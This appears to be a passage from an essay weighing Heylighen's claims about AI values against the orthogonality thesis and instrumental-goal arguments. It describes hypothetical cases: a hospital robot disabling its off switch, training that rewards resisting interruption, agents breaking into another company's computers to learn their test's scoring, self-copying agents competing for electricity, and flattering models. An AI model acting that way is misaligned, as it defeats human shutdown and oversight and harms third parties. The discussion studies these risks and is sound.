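Heylighen thinks that language models have *acquired preferences* but no *inherent values*. They learn to imitate human judgements, but they don't produce their own parts or have to keep themselves going. If the electricity fails, a model stops and does nothing to get the power back. He adds that a model may write that a message makes it anxious, but the message doesn't change the model's connections, so no trace of the anxiety remains once somebody deletes the conversation.

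*Narrow and general intelligence* (Markose, Prescott and colleagues, 2026), an editorial for a collection of journal papers, describes a related view. Many of the collection's editors think the breadth of human intelligence comes from having to stay alive in changing and often hostile conditions. They also connect life with the ability to set one's own goals.

Heylighen draws a real distinction about where preferences come from and whom they benefit, but those differences may have little effect on what a system does. People acquire many of their values too. A man whose parents raised him as a vegetarian may refuse meat all his life, even when he is hungry and it would do him good. Avoiding meat is still one of his values, because it reliably guides his choices. Heylighen's hierarchy includes social norms, which nobody is born with, and he describes reinforcement learning as another form of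 vicarious selection.

The example of the deleted conversation is also less relevant to values than to feelings. A passing mood may leave no trace in a model, but the preferences it got from training are stored in its connections and carry over between conversations. Researchers have measured fairly consistent preferences in large models. A system can also choose some of its own goals without having to stay alive. The simulated robot arm selected what to practise, though people wrote the formula it used.

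Heylighen has a stronger case when he says that biological values are more persistent than those of AI models. Rewording a question can change a model's apparent preferences, and training on a few thousand bad examples can make a polite model hostile. Making most people enjoy bitter poison would take much more. This difference is a matter of degree, and better training might reduce it.

### Can intelligence be separated from values?

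The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't change your position on the other.

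Heylighen argues that no real intelligence could work this way, because of the frame problem. With 10,000 words to choose from at each position, a 500-word answer could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check how many paperclips each would produce. A mind needs something to direct its attention to the few options worth considering, and in animals, values do this. For example, fear makes a deer notice a snapping twig.

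Language models take a shortcut by continuing a text in whatever way is plausible given what people have written. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, since most writers want their readers to approve of what they say. If someone asks a model to design the most productive paperclip factory, it will look for better machines and materials. Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest using human bodies as raw material at zero, because that is so far from anything an engineer would write.

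This is a good reason to expect language models to have more common sense than the paperclip maker. A mind needs some way to judge which options deserve attention, but that judgment can serve almost any goal. The Go program that learned by playing against itself has only the goal of winning. It ignores nearly all possible sequences of moves because it has learned from experience which ones are promising. None of its standards is moral, and a version trained to lose as quickly as possible would develop quite different standards.

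Heylighen also overstates how hard it is to pursue a single goal. He is right that nobody could list and remove every obstacle to making paperclips, because the list would include rust, termites, nesting birds and countless other things. But a system with one goal doesn't need the best possible plan. A company that pursues only profit can't calculate the effect of every decision, yet it may still make a great deal of money and do a lot of harm.

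Heylighen's own account of language models partly supports Bostrom. He observes that different prompts can lead a model to answers that seem to imply inconsistent values. The model's knowledge stays the same while its apparent values change, so the two must be at least partly separable. Human text also contains villains, fraudsters and propaganda. A model that can predict what a murderer in a novel will do next has learned something about murder as well as about why it is wrong. Heylighen accepts that developers need to train models to refuse harmful requests, which would hardly be necessary if knowledge always came with good values.

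Bostrom's thesis needs the qualifier "more or less" because it has exceptions. For example, a system whose only goal was to switch itself off immediately would have little opportunity to become intelligent. The thesis is also about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. A model that learns from human writing may well be more likely to acquire roughly human values than the single goal of making paperclips.

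### Does a desire for power require natural selection?

Heylighen argues that AI systems won't have a drive to dominate people. Animals compete for limited food and mates, so selection has favoured those that seize resources and push rivals aside. He attributes wars and palace plots to the same instinct. Developers and users instead select AI systems for usefulness, which he expects will make the systems submissive. He worries more that they will flatter people and encourage delusions.

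The main objection is that a system could seek power without an instinct for it. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that some *instrumental goals*, which are pursued as a means to other goals, are useful for almost any purpose. These goals include getting resources, staying in operation and removing obstacles.

Suppose a robot has to deliver medicine in a hospital where people sometimes switch it off by mistake. It has a 90% chance of succeeding if it leaves its off switch alone and 97% if it disables the switch first. A robot that ranks plans only by their chance of success will disable the switch, although nobody gave it a desire to survive.

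Heylighen would reply that an intelligent system has many values, which keep one another in check. If the robot also subtracted 20 percentage points for disabling the switch, that plan would score 77 and the robot would leave the switch alone. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the robot having the right additional values and giving them enough weight, which the lack of an evolutionary history doesn't guarantee.

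Training could also produce something like a survival instinct without reproduction. If a system gets no reward whenever someone interrupts it, training will strengthen whatever behaviour prevented interruptions. Selecting for usefulness would favour a system that finishes its tasks, and so perhaps one that resists being stopped.

An AI can also do harm without wanting power. Suppose a developer tests AI agents on security tasks, and the agents break into another company's computers to find out how the scoring works. They would have done harm as a means to another end, even though no history of competing for food or mates had shaped them.

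Heylighen could fairly say that such agents would want information about their test, not lasting control over anyone, so they wouldn't be seeking power for its own sake. Their break-ins could still harm the people whose computers they entered, but an imagined case can show only that this kind of harm is possible, not how likely it is.

Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, those that were best at spreading would become more common, even if they were of little use to people. Agents that need electricity to run and multiply might then compete with people for it. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the ability to copy themselves.
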